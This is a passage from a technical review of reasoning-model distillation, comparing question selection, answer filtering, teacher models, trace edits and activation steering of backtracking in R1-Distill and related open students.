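Deduplication had little effect. Averaged over the three levels of repeated sampling, models trained on the science datasets scored 35.7% with all copies kept, 35.7% with exact copies removed and 35.1% with near copies removed. The final pipeline removes exact copies in mathematics and science but keeps them in code.

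### Checking the teacher's answers

To test answer filters fairly, Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers, applied each filter and then drew 31,600 of the answers that passed. A filter therefore couldn't lose merely by leaving a smaller dataset. The results for mathematics questions were:

| Filter | Average of eight tests | Mathematics tests | Code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, all 63,200 answers | 41.9 | 65.6 | 15.2 |
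| Random half | 41.6 | 64.8 | 14.9 |
| Shortest answers | 41.1 | 63.7 | 14.8 |
| Remove non-English answers | 41.1 | 63.1 | 14.2 |
| Keep answers that GPT judges correct | 40.0 | 61.4 | 13.1 |
| Remove long paragraphs | 38.0 | 64.5 | 5.7 |

No filter beat random selection. The student trained on answers that GPT judged correct scored 1.6 points lower than the random-selection student on average and 3.4 points lower on the mathematics tests. The two code runs differed by 1.1 points, so this is modest evidence that checking answers hurts and fairly good evidence that it doesn't help much, at this size and with these questions.

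One possible reason is that an answer filter also removes a larger share of the hard questions than of the easy ones. Suppose half of the questions are easy, and the teacher gets 95% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. Keeping only correct answers would reduce the share of hard questions from 50% to 34%. The pipeline had just selected questions for their difficulty, so the filter would partly undo that selection.

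Two of these filters matter for R1-Distill because DeepSeek also removed mixed-language traces and long paragraphs from its reasoning data. In the table, nearly all of the loss from removing long paragraphs is on code tests, and this student had trained only on mathematics questions. DeepSeek's dataset contains more than 200,000 code examples, which could well prevent that loss, so the experiment doesn't show that DeepSeek's long-paragraph filter was a mistake.

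The best way to filter answers in code was with a fastText classifier, and in science it was to keep the eight longest answers to each question. Neither method did much better than training on all the answers, so the team left answer filtering out of OpenThoughts3.

### Verified and unverified versions of OpenThoughts-114K

The older OpenThoughts-114K used answer checks, and Guha and colleagues later trained students on its unverified version to test the effect of those checks. Each cell gives the score of the student trained on verified data, followed by the score of the student trained on unverified data.

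| Student | Average | Mathematics | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 41.9 / 45.0 | 62.0 / 64.6 | 21.8 / 24.2 | 41.9 / 46.9 |
| 32B | 64.5 / 62.1 | 83.7 / 81.4 | 45.8 / 43.8 | 63.7 / 60.5 |

Verification seems to hurt the 7B student's performance and help the 32B student's. If the team used all 173,000 responses, the unverified dataset is also about 50% larger, which might explain the 7B result but not the 32B one.

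The science scores call for caution because they change the most for both students, even though the pipeline never checked science answers. The science examples should therefore be much the same in both versions. Better mathematics data could improve science scores indirectly, but then it is odd that the scores rose for one student and fell for the other. Retraining each student with a different random seed, on datasets of equal size, would show whether the pattern is real.

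How a developer checks answers may matter more than whether it checks them. When the team replaced the language-model judge with Math-Verify, a rule-based tool from Hugging Face, the dataset shrank from 114,000 examples to 83,000. The student trained on the smaller dataset scored 82.2% on MATH500, compared with 89.0% for the original, with the same answer extractor used for both. The reduction in size is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since much larger changes in dataset size moved MATH500 scores less in the OpenThoughts3 experiments. Math-Verify may have thrown out correct answers in unusual formats, as Sky-T1's parser did.

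Filtering code answers gave a similar result. The team had GPT-4o-mini write unit tests for Python answers and removed the answers that failed. It then trained one student on 16,000 filtered examples and another on 16,000 chosen at random. The student trained on filtered examples scored lower on all three code benchmarks, by 2.5 points on LiveCodeBench. Tests written by a small model may be wrong, so this result isn't evidence against checking code with reliable tests.

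Removing proof questions, whose answers are hard to check automatically, lowered the 7B student's average from 41.9% to 39.4%. Almost all of the loss was again on code tests, where the score of the student trained without proofs had a standard error of 2.9 points, so the drop is weak evidence that proof questions help.

Open-R1's verified data can't show whether verification improves the student model, because none of the ten experiments Hugging Face lists behind OpenR1-Distill-7B compares verified with unverified traces. They vary the position encoding, the learning rate, packing and the mix of subjects. Verifying answers was a sensible custom that the Open-R1 and OpenThoughts-114K teams followed, but OpenThoughts3 dropped it after testing it on a 7B student. In the only direct comparison among these projects for a 32B student, training on verified traces scored 2.4 points higher.

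### Two meanings of diversity

Much of the disagreement about diversity comes from using the word in two senses. The s1 team meant the number of subjects in a dataset, such as geometry and quantum theory, while in the OpenThoughts3 mixing experiment it meant the number of collections that supplied the questions. A single collection can cover many subjects, so a developer can follow both teams by choosing one or two good collections and spreading the questions across their subjects.

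The OpenThoughts3 experiment changed quality along with diversity. The team added sources in order of rank, so a mixture of 16 includes many that had done badly alone. Those weaker sources would likely lower scores even if variety itself were harmless. A better test of variety would compare a mixture of four equally good sources with each source alone.

The two studies also used different baselines. The s1 team compared its selection with a random draw from a pool it had barely filtered for difficulty. Guha and colleagues compared their mixtures with the best of 27 code sources, a much harder baseline to beat. An unbalanced draw of only 1,000 examples could also leave out a whole subject, which is far less likely with 31,600.

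The two sets of results agree more than the teams' advice suggests. In both, spreading the data widely without regard to quality or difficulty scored lowest. Both final recipes also favour questions that need long answers, and both are very selective. The s1 team kept 1.7% of its questions. Filtering, deduplication and random sampling reduced the mathematics part of OpenThoughts3 from 3 million questions to about 53,000, or 1.8%.

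### How selection changes reflection

Question selection affects the student's writing habits as well as its scores. R1 writes much longer traces for hard competition problems than for simple ones, so removing easy questions makes the average training trace longer and may also increase reflection. The student that Li and colleagues trained on QwQ traces wrote about six times as many reflective keywords per response on AIME 2024 as on MATH500. If teachers behave similarly, replacing MATH500-level questions with AIME-level ones would increase the number of these keywords in the training traces by a similar factor, even with the same teacher and number of examples.

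Removing easy questions also removes examples where a short trace is enough. DeepSeek's data include some easy questions, since one of its three published examples is a beginner's coding exercise. If s1-32B turned out to backtrack more on simple problems than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the choice of questions would be one plausible cause.

s1K adds another complication because its sampling favoured long Gemini traces and the student then trained on those same traces. A trace can be long because the question is hard, or because Gemini happened to go round in circles on that attempt. The sampling favours both. In s1K-1.1, R1 answered the same questions afresh, so the questions are still harder than average but nobody picked the individual traces for their length. OpenThoughts3 is more like s1K-1.1 in this respect, because its length filter measured another model's direct answers before QwQ wrote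 any traces.

Answer filters can have similar side effects. Guha and colleagues trained their code classifier with R1's answers to competitive programming problems as good examples and GPT-4o-mini's answers as bad ones. GPT-4o-mini is an ordinary chat model, so the classifier could easily tell the two apart by phrases like "Wait". A developer using this filter to improve quality could end up selecting for reflection. Removing wrong answers may have the opposite effect, since wrong answers tend to be longer.

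Nobody seems to have published counts of reflective phrases before and after any of these filters, although the public datasets make this possible. OpenThoughts-114K and its unverified pool are the obvious datasets for measuring the effect of correctness checks. OpenThoughts3 is better for studying length because it has 16 answers to each question. Researchers could train one student on the eight shortest answers to every question and another on the eight longest. Both students would have the same questions and teacher, so any difference in how often they backtrack would come from the choice of traces. In the mathematics experiment, choosing short answers lowered accuracy by only half a point on average, so the two students might also be close in accuracy.

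### The cost of testing one stage at a time

Fixing the winner of each stage before testing the next saves a lot of computing. The main OpenThoughts3 results cover five levels of mixing, nine combinations of deduplication and repeated sampling, six answer filters for mathematics, and three teachers. Testing every combination would take 5 × 9 × 6 × 3 = 810 datasets, while testing one stage at a time takes 23.

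But a stage-by-stage search misses choices that help only in combination. Subject balancing in s1 may be an example. It looked worse than random selection when the team tried it alone, so such a search on AIME would have rejected it, yet it is part of the procedure that produced s1K, the best 1,000-example set in the comparison.

Guha and colleagues tested answer filters on R1's answers before switching to QwQ as the teacher. If the two teachers make different kinds of mistakes, a filter that was useless for R1's answers might be worthwhile for QwQ's. They also used a 7B student throughout the search, and the comparison on OpenThoughts-114K suggests that a 32B student may respond differently to wrong answers.

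Judging every option by all eight benchmarks is also a problem because a dataset of mathematics questions can be chosen or rejected for its code scores, as happened with long paragraphs, even though the final dataset has 250,000 separate code examples. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether benefits that carry over from one subject to another remain once the subjects are mixed.

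OpenThinker3-7B did well on three of the four benchmarks not used in the search, including AIME 2025, so the recipe as a whole isn't merely fitted to the tests used to choose it. On the fourth, Humanity's Last Exam, it scored below its own starting model. These overall results don't show that each choice in the recipe was right. The decision to skip answer checks would be one of the easiest to retest, because OpenThoughts3 still includes the wrong answers. Someone could grade QwQ's 16 answers to each mathematics question, then train 7B and 32B students on correct and random subsets of the same size, with the same mix of questions in both.

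## How the teacher and the content of the traces change the model

After choosing the questions, the developer chooses a teacher model to answer them. Most of the early open projects used R1. Later comparisons suggest that a teacher's benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much its students learn, even though they are the obvious basis for choosing one. Other researchers have kept one teacher and edited its traces to find out which parts a student needs.

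### A weaker model can be the better teacher

Guha and colleagues had three open-weight models answer the same questions with the same sampling settings: R1, QwQ-32B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 answers from each teacher.

| Questions | Teacher | Average of eight tests | Mathematics | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
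| Code | QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 58.7 | 29.5 | 44.6 |
| Code | R1 | 42.3 | 54.7 | 27.2 | 46.5 |
| Code | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 52.1 | 0.5 | 37.2 |
| Mathematics | QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 71.6 | 10.9 | 53.2 |
| Mathematics | R1 | 41.6 | 64.8 | 14.9 | 46.7 |
| Mathematics | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 30.6 | 49.0 | 7.1 | 38.2 |

Students trained on QwQ's traces scored higher on average than R1's students for both code and mathematics questions, although R1 outscores QwQ by 9 points on CodeElo, 8 on GPQA Diamond and 23 on JEEBench. Each score comes from one trained student, and two similar datasets in the same project gave averages 1.1 points apart, so the 1.9-point lead for code questions could partly be luck. The lead for mathematics questions is larger, and most of it comes from a 6.8-point advantage on the mathematics tests.

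The models trained on Phi's answers scored lower on average than their starting model, which scores 31.2%. The one trained on Phi's code answers scored 0.5% on code tests, down from 17.3% before training. Training is unlikely to have removed so much of the model's programming ability. The model may have written its programs in a form the scoring software couldn't run, or used up its tokens before finishing, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of Phi's reasoning.

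QwQ may have an advantage here because it and the student are both Qwen models, which could make its phrasing easier for the student to learn. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same two sets of answers would test this. If R1 were the better teacher for Llama, developers would have to choose a teacher to suit the student.

The older QwQ-32B-Preview did worse than R1 as a teacher. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 traces from each, R1's student averaged 73.2% on four mathematics tests and QwQ-32B-Preview's averaged 62.0%. The developers of the two datasets also prepared them differently. Still, the student had caught up with QwQ-32B-Preview after 7,000 traces, so a teacher probably needs to be clearly better than the student to be worth imitating. If several teachers are clearly better, how their traces are written may matter more than a few points on benchmarks.

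A student model doesn't necessarily pick up its teacher's weaknesses. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 42.5% on the instruction-following test. Its student started with a much higher score and stayed within 3 points of it after training on 17,000 of QwQ's traces.

### Three teachers and 1.89 million questions

Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, compared teachers on a much larger scale. They collected answers to the same 1.89 million questions from R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B and their own team's AM-Thinking-v1, a 32-billion-parameter model built at the Chinese company Beike. They sampled each teacher repeatedly until a response passed an automatic check, then trained Qwen2.5-32B separately on each teacher's answers.

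| | AM-Thinking-v1's student | Qwen3's student | R1's student |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 84.3 | 79.4 | 70.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.2 | 62.2 | 52.8 |
| MATH500 | 98.4 | 93.9 | 95.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, October 2024 to February 2025 | 65.9 | 59.6 | 57.0 |
| Tokens per response, AIME 2024 | 15,274 | 13,516 | 11,854 |
| Tokens per response, MATH500 | 3,496 | 6,429 | 3,613 |
| Tokens per response, LiveCodeBench | 23,427 | 13,577 | 30,731 |

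The student trained on AM-Thinking-v1's traces beat the one trained on R1's by the equivalent of four problems on AIME 2024 and almost six on AIME 2025, averaged over 64 responses to each problem. All the training responses had passed the same kind of check, so differences in the share of correct answers are unlikely to explain the gap. AM-Thinking-v1 is the team's own model, and the team trained only one student per teacher. But it released the traces from AM-Thinking-v1 and Qwen3, so other groups can repeat the comparison between those two teachers.

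Tian and colleagues suggest that AM-Thinking-v1's traces are better because they have lower perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability that a separate 32B model assigns to each token. A perplexity of 2.5 means the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely tokens. The average perplexity was 2.5 for AM-Thinking-v1, 2.9 for R1 and 3.0 for Qwen3.

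That ranking doesn't fit the results very well. Qwen3's traces were the hardest to predict, yet the student trained on them beat the one trained on R1's traces on three of the four tests. The team also discarded responses with high perplexity, using a different threshold for each teacher, so the average perplexities partly reflect those thresholds. Repetitive text can also have low perplexity without being good training material.

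How much a student shortens its thinking on easier problems depends on the teacher, even when the questions are identical. R1's student wrote 3.3 times as many tokens on AIME 2024 as on MATH500. The ratio was 4.4 for AM-Thinking-v1's student and 2.1 for Qwen3's. A finding that R1-Distill models overthink easy problems might therefore not hold for a student of another teacher.

The model trained on R1's traces in this experiment would also have been a good stand-in for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Both are Qwen2.5-32B models trained on R1's answers to a mixture of reasoning and general questions, and their AIME 2024 scores are close, at 70.9% for the experiment's model and 72.6% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. But Tian and colleagues did not release their R1 traces, because R1 data were already easy to obtain elsewhere.

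### The same thousand questions, answered by Gemini and R1

Muennighoff and colleagues trained two student models, s1-32B and s1.1-32B, with the same procedure on the same 1,000 questions. Researchers can inspect both training sets in full. The table gives the models' scores without budget forcing.

| | s1-32B | s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Gemini Flash Thinking | R1 |
| Training traces judged correct | 53.6 | 63.0 |
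| MATH500 | 92.6 | 94.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.6 | 60.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 26.7 | 50.0 |

R1's student did better on every test, by nine questions on MATH500, eight on GPQA Diamond, two on AIME 2024 and seven on AIME 2025. Only the AIME 2025 gap is large relative to the number of questions. If the two scores on that test were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 12 points, so the 23-point gap is suggestive but not conclusive.

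The scores also come from one response per problem. Muennighoff and colleagues generated the responses without deliberate randomness, but warn that results can still change between runs. A tiny numerical discrepancy can change one token after thousands of identical ones and lead to a different answer.

Budget forcing also affected the two students differently. Adding "Wait" up to four times raised s1-32B's score on AIME 2025 from 26.7% to 36.7%, while adding it once or twice left s1.1-32B at 50.0%. Training on R1's traces may already have made s1.1-32B check its work more thoroughly, but its score would also stay flat if the remaining problems were too hard for it.

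The comparison favors Gemini somewhat, because its performance influenced the choice of questions. Of the 384 questions that skipped the usual selection, the AIME and GPQA questions were included because Gemini had answered them correctly, and the MATH questions because it had answered them correctly and at length. If all 384 of those traces are correct, only about 152 of the other 616 (25%) are. R1's answers played no part in the selection, but R1 still produced more correct traces overall.

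R1's student may have done better because more of R1's traces were correct or because R1 writes more useful traces. Training both students only on questions that both teachers answered correctly would separate these explanations. Trace length is another possible cause. s1K contains 4.7 million tokens, or about 4,700 per example. Anyone can count the tokens in R1's version for comparison, and can also compare how often each teacher wrote "Wait".

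Muennighoff and colleagues also tried traces from Anthropic's Claude 3.7, and report without figures that they worked less well than R1's.

### Editing the traces

Switching teachers changes a trace's style, length, methods and mistakes at once. Li and colleagues tried to separate these by editing 4,618 mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, all with correct final answers. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each edited version with the same settings and tested the resulting models on MATH500, OlympiadBench, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024.

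Some of the edits changed the content of the traces. The team replaced the correct traces with an equal number that reached wrong answers, or replaced some digits with random ones. In another version, GPT-4o-mini found sentences containing reflective keywords such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "But", and the team removed a fraction of those sentences.

Other edits changed the structure of the traces. The team used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to divide each trace into steps, starting a new one wherever QwQ backtracked, checked its work or otherwise interrupted its line of thought. They then shuffled the steps, deleted some, or replaced some with steps from other correct traces. They left the worked solution after each trace unchanged.

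| Training traces | Average of four tests | Average of MATH500 and OlympiadBench | AIME problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.2 | 66.2 | 5 |
| Correct, unedited | 66.3 | 73.9 | 12 |
| Wrong answers | 63.1 | 72.4 | 9 |
| 20% of digits random | 64.5 | 72.8 | 9 |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2 | 71.3 | 11 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 | 70.2 | 9 |
| All digits random | 2.7 | 4.1 | 0 |
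| 20% of keywords removed | 62.3 | 71.7 | 10 |
| 50% of keywords removed | 65.9 | 72.2 | 11 |
| All keywords removed | 63.0 | 70.5 | 10 |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3 | 70.5 | 10 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 | 64.8 | 8 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 65.5 | 7 |
| 33% of steps deleted | 62.3 | 73.0 | 7 |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5 | 66.2 | 8 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 | 62.3 | 4 |
| 33% of steps replaced | 63.7 | 71.9 | 10 |
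| 67% of steps replaced | 52.0 | 63.9 | 6 |
| All steps replaced | 44.5 | 59.1 | 3 |

Li and colleagues print an average of 56.7% for the starting model, but its four scores average 54.2%, the figure they give elsewhere in the paper. Measured against 56.7%, full shuffling appears to push the student slightly below its starting point, but measured against 54.2%, the student keeps about 2 points of its 12-point gain.

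Li and colleagues conclude that a student learns from the structure of a trace and that the content of individual steps has little effect. In the table, a student trained on traces that all ended in wrong answers scored 63.1%, while one trained on correct steps in random order scored 56.1%.

### Does structure matter more than content?

Training on unedited traces raised the student's average score by about 12 points. The gain was 3.2 points smaller when the traces had wrong answers, 3.3 points smaller when all the keywords were deleted, and 4.3 points smaller when 70% of the digits were randomised. Each content edit therefore appears to have removed roughly a quarter to a third of the gain, which is more than "minimal impact" suggests.

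These losses are uncertain because Li and colleagues report no repeated training runs or confidence intervals. Removing 20% of the keywords lowered the average more than removing all of them, while removing half hardly changed it. There is no obvious reason for that pattern, so chance could easily shift a score by 3 points. The AIME results are even less reliable. The students trained on wrong answers, partly random digits or traces missing some keywords all scored within three problems of the student trained on unedited traces, and the standard error for a single run at this level is nearly three problems.

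The student with entirely random digits rules out the simplest version of the claim. Its traces kept their structure, and it scored 2.7%. A little arithmetic suggests why it did so badly when the student with 70% random digits did well. If $r$ is the share of digits replaced, the original digit still appears in a given position with probability

$$(1-r) + \frac{r}{10}$$

because one random digit in ten happens to match the original. With $r = 0.7$ this is 37%, and each of the nine other digits appears only 7% of the time. The right digit is still by far the likeliest, so a student could learn to write it despite the noise. With $r = 1$, every digit appears 10% of the time, and the student can learn only to guess.

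The calculation is simplified because it ignores that random digits earlier in a trace also make later ones harder to predict. Still, it suggests that the numbers matter, but students can tolerate many wrong ones as long as the right ones remain the most common.

The traces in the wrong-answer test came from attempts that QwQ got wrong, so they probably covered harder questions and ran longer. Harder questions tend to improve training, so they could have hidden some of the damage from the errors. A trace with a wrong final answer may also contain many correct steps.

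Shuffling, deleting or replacing a third of the steps hurt students no more than the content edits did. These students averaged between 62.3% and 63.7%, much like those trained on wrong answers or without keywords. Structural edits to two thirds of the steps did much more harm, but moving two thirds of the steps can't be measured on the same scale as changing two thirds of the digits.

Structure and content are also hard to separate. A step taken from another problem has the wrong content too, sometimes from another branch of mathematics. Even shuffling steps puts results before the calculations that produce them, so the student must predict numbers that nothing earlier in the trace supports. Random digits create a similar problem. Students may learn badly whenever the preceding text doesn't help predict what comes next. Researchers could test this by measuring the starting model's loss on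 each edited dataset and checking whether datasets with lower loss produce students with higher scores.

The experiment better supports a narrower conclusion, that reflective language by itself doesn't improve accuracy. After training on traces with 67% of their steps deleted, the student used 90 reflective keywords per AIME problem, while the starting model used almost none. Yet the two models had the same average score on MATH500 and OlympiadBench. Li and colleagues describe the increase in keywords as 45-fold, but their table gives the starting model between 0.00 and 0.01 keywords per response, so the raw counts are more informative than the ratio.

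The students trained on shuffled steps wrote even more. The student trained with all steps shuffled averaged 18,054 tokens and 210 keywords per response on AIME. Over 92% of its responses opened with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", even though there was nothing yet to reconsider. Students trained on borrowed steps sometimes announced a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

It is less clear that shuffling made the student use more keywords than training on the original traces would have. One table in the paper lists 143 keywords per AIME problem for the student trained on unedited traces, and another lists 261 for what appears to be the same student. Even so, a count of "Wait" can't show whether a student is checking its work effectively. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, found a similar problem inside models, where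 45% to 90% of candidate reasoning features responded when a few words associated with them were inserted into ordinary text.

Removing reflective keywords from the traces didn't necessarily remove the checking, because a model can reject an approach without writing "Wait". Li and colleagues give keyword counts for the structural edits but not for this one, so their results don't show whether a student trained without the keywords still used them. That count would be the most useful measurement for explaining where R1-Distill's habit came from.

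Correct solutions did not substitute for long reasoning traces, and training on them alone made the model worse. When Li and colleagues trained the same model on short worked solutions from NuminaMath, its average fell from 54.2% to 43.8%. Training it instead on only QwQ's final solutions, with the thinking removed, lowered the average to 49.5%, and its AIME responses averaged about 620 tokens, shorter than the starting model's.

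### Moving conclusions ahead of the reasoning

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) later tested a much smaller change of order in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*. They wanted companies to be able to show users a readable trace that competitors would gain little from copying. They first rewrote conversational passages such as "Hmm, let me see" as plain statements. Then, within each segment of a trace, they moved the intermediate conclusions ahead of the reasoning that led to them.

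The rewritten traces stayed close to the originals. On a measure of overlapping wording, 91% of the original segments had a close match, and most people who compared the two versions judged them about equally informative. However, the students trained on the rewritten traces all scored lower. The table gives averages over MATH500, AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond.

| Starting model | Dataset | Original traces | Rewritten traces |
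|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Bespoke-Stratos-17k | 32.4 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Bespoke-Stratos-17k | 49.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Bespoke-Stratos-17k | 46.0 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Bespoke-Stratos-17k | 60.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bespoke-Stratos-17k | 69.8 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | OpenThoughts-114K | 56.1 | 43.6 |

Ding and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each AIME problem and four to every other question, so their scores are steadier than those from single runs. All six students lost at least 6 points, and students trained on many rewritten traces still did worse than students trained on fewer originals. Four of the starting models are Qwen checkpoints that DeepSeek also used for R1-Distill, and the original traces came from R1. The result is therefore more relevant to R1-Distill than the experiment with QwQ's traces is.

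This supports the view that order matters, but Ding and colleagues tested the two edits only in combination, so some of the damage may come from removing the conversational phrases. They argue that these phrases have a strong effect because training makes the largest updates on tokens to which the student assigns low probability. "Hmm" and "Wait" had below-average probabilities throughout training, so they kept producing large updates.

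However, a large update isn't necessarily useful. In Li and colleagues' experiment, removing every reflective keyword lowered a 32B student's score by 3.3 points, about half of what the 32B student lost here. The two experiments used different tests and traces, so this comparison is only a rough guide to how much of the loss here came from the change in wording.

The rewriting itself may also have done harm, because the models that did it could have introduced mistakes or awkward transitions. GPT-4o rewrote Bespoke-Stratos-17k, and a 1.5B model trained to imitate GPT-4o rewrote OpenThoughts-114K. A useful control would be to have the same models rephrase each trace without moving its conclusions. Comparing students trained on the rephrased traces with students trained on the reordered ones would show the effect of order much more clearly.

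### Tracing a student's output back to its data

Edits show how a whole class of passages affects a student. Influence functions address a narrower question, namely which training examples made a particular response more likely. In the standard form, the influence of a training example $z$ on a response $z'$ is

$$I(z, z') = -\nabla_\theta L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\nabla_\theta$ is its gradient with respect to the model's weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A negative value means that giving $z$ slightly more weight in training would lower the loss on $z'$, making that response more likely. Researchers can estimate this without retraining the model, although $H$ is far too large to compute exactly for a model with billions of weights.

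*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applies a version of the method that needs less compute to supervised fine-tuning for reasoning. Hard math and code examples had the most influence on math reasoning, while easy coding tasks contributed most to code reasoning.

The mathematics result agrees with the retraining experiments by Guha and colleagues, which produced better students by selecting questions that drew long answers. The code result seems to conflict with those experiments, in which the hardest programming questions worked best. The two groups may define difficulty differently, and Guha and colleagues started from sources made up largely of code-golf puzzles and competition problems. Influence functions also estimate the effect of a small change in an example's weight, which may not predict the effect of replacing most of the dataset. Retraining is the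 stronger evidence where the two methods disagree.

Researchers could use the same method to study reflection by taking a response in which an open student writes "Wait", measuring the loss on that word alone, and ranking the training traces by their influence on that loss. If the most influential traces used "Wait" at similar points in an argument, that would support the idea that the student learned the habit by imitation. If they contained no such passages, the student might have developed it more indirectly. The calculation needs the training traces, so nobody outside DeepSeek can do this for an R1-Distill model.

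s1K is small enough to check such a ranking by retraining. At 7 H100 hours per student, removing each of its 1,000 examples in turn would take 7,000 hours, and variation between runs would probably hide the effect of any single trace. Removing the 100 most influential traces and, separately, 100 random ones would take only 14 hours.

*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) studies the origin of individual sentences in reasoning distillation. One simple way to trace a sentence's origin is to compare the probabilities that the student, its teacher and its starting model give it in the same context. Suppose the student gives a sentence a probability of 20%, the teacher 30% and the starting model 0.1%. The student probably learned it through distillation. If the starting model also gave it 20%, there would be little reason to attribute the sentence to the teacher.

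This kind of comparison needs only the models' weights, so researchers could also apply it to R1-Distill. The result would be slightly less exact, because DeepSeek took R1-Distill's reasoning traces from an unfinished checkpoint of R1. The comparison also can't identify which traces are responsible, and it can't show the source of a sentence to which all three models assign a high probability.

The same reasoning applies to whole answers. Most studies of distillation lack a question-by-question comparison, but *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) includes one for medical multiple-choice questions. The starting model answered each question 64 times, and its most common answer counted as its choice. The table covers questions it got wrong and shows how many of them the distilled model got right by the same method.

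| Test | Correct answer was the starting model's second most common | Correct answer never appeared in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 123 of 196 | 7 of 48 |
| MedBullets5 | 22 of 47 | 4 of 78 |
| MedMCQA | 222 of 700 | 4 of 287 |

Distillation mostly helped where the starting model was already close to choosing the right answer. This fits the hypothesis that fine-tuning brings out abilities a model already has. It doesn't show whether the same is true of competition mathematics, where the model has no short list of answers to choose from.

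## Reflection and backtracking: steering results and the word "Wait"

Most research on backtracking studies finished R1-Distill models rather than their training traces. Researchers find activations connected with "Wait" and change them while the model generates text. These experiments have led to fairly specific claims about where backtracking comes from. Nobody seems to have repeated the main experiments on OpenThinker, s1.1, Sky-T1 or OpenR1-Distill, although a LoRA study did find directions that fire on "Wait" in a student model with known traces. Experiments on the open models could still settle a good deal, and the best model to use depends on the claim.

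### Turning backtracking up and down

Venhoff and colleagues (2025) steered R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the 1.5B and 14B Qwen students. The models wrote up to 1,000 tokens on each of 500 reasoning tasks, and GPT-4o labelled the passages by behaviour. Backtracking meant dropping the current approach for another, and uncertainty estimation meant stating how sure the model was.

They computed a steering vector for each behaviour at every layer, using the labelled passages and the token just before each one, and then had to choose a layer. Testing every vector directly would be slow, so they estimated its effect from a gradient:

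$$\Delta L \approx \mathbf{u}^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{a}}$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is the vector, $\mathbf{a}$ is the activation at that layer, and $L$ measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move. They picked the layer with the largest effect, ignoring early layers whose vectors mostly encoded particular words. For backtracking this was layer 12 in the Llama student, 17 in the 1.5B Qwen student and 29 in the 14B one.

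In all three models, adding the vectors made backtracking and uncertainty more frequent on 50 new tasks, and subtracting them made both less frequent. Because of the 1,000-token limit, the experiment covers only the opening of a long trace. In Tian and colleagues' comparison of teachers, the student trained on R1's traces averaged 3,613 tokens even on MATH500.

The result shows that these three models have a direction that controls backtracking, but not whether training on R1's traces created it. None of the three has a close open match, so a repeat of the experiment should use R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, OpenR1-Distill-7B and their shared starting model. Comparing the two Bespoke-Stratos students could show whether size matters. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* reports that Bespoke Labs trained the 7B and 32B versions on the same 16,700 examples by the same procedure.

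A vector made by subtracting averages can also contain things other than backtracking. Reflective passages may come later in a trace, or in longer traces, and the subtraction picks up those differences too. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Steering*, try to remove some of this in Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3-8B and QwQ-32B. They take out the part of the vector that points along the average activation of all the reasoning text, then weaken whatever the model has along the remaining direction:

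$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{d}\,\mathbf{d}^{\top}\mathbf{h}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation and $\mathbf{d}$ is the cleaned direction, a unit vector. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the component completely. On 350 MATH500 problems not used to find the direction, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote 23.4% fewer thinking tokens and its accuracy hardly changed. The researchers chose the strength after seeing results, so the saving may be slightly overstated.

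Comparisons between an open student and R1-Distill should use vectors cleaned in a similar way. Otherwise two models could appear to share a backtracking direction when they only share a general direction for reasoning text. QwQ-32B is also the teacher of OpenThinker3-7B, so researchers could steer both models and read the traces from QwQ-32B that OpenThinker3-7B was trained on.

### A direction that existed before distillation

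In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the backtracking direction in Llama-3.1-8B, the base model for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They generated traces for 300 prompts with the distilled model and used GPT-4o to mark where the traces backtracked. They ran the traces through both models and computed one vector from each model's activations at layer 10. They used activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence, so that the vectors would capture what leads up to it.

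The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would typically score within a few hundredths of zero, so these are clearly related. When Ward and colleagues added either vector to the distilled model, it wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but neither vector made the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, backtrack. They conclude that fine-tuning repurposed a representation the base model already had.

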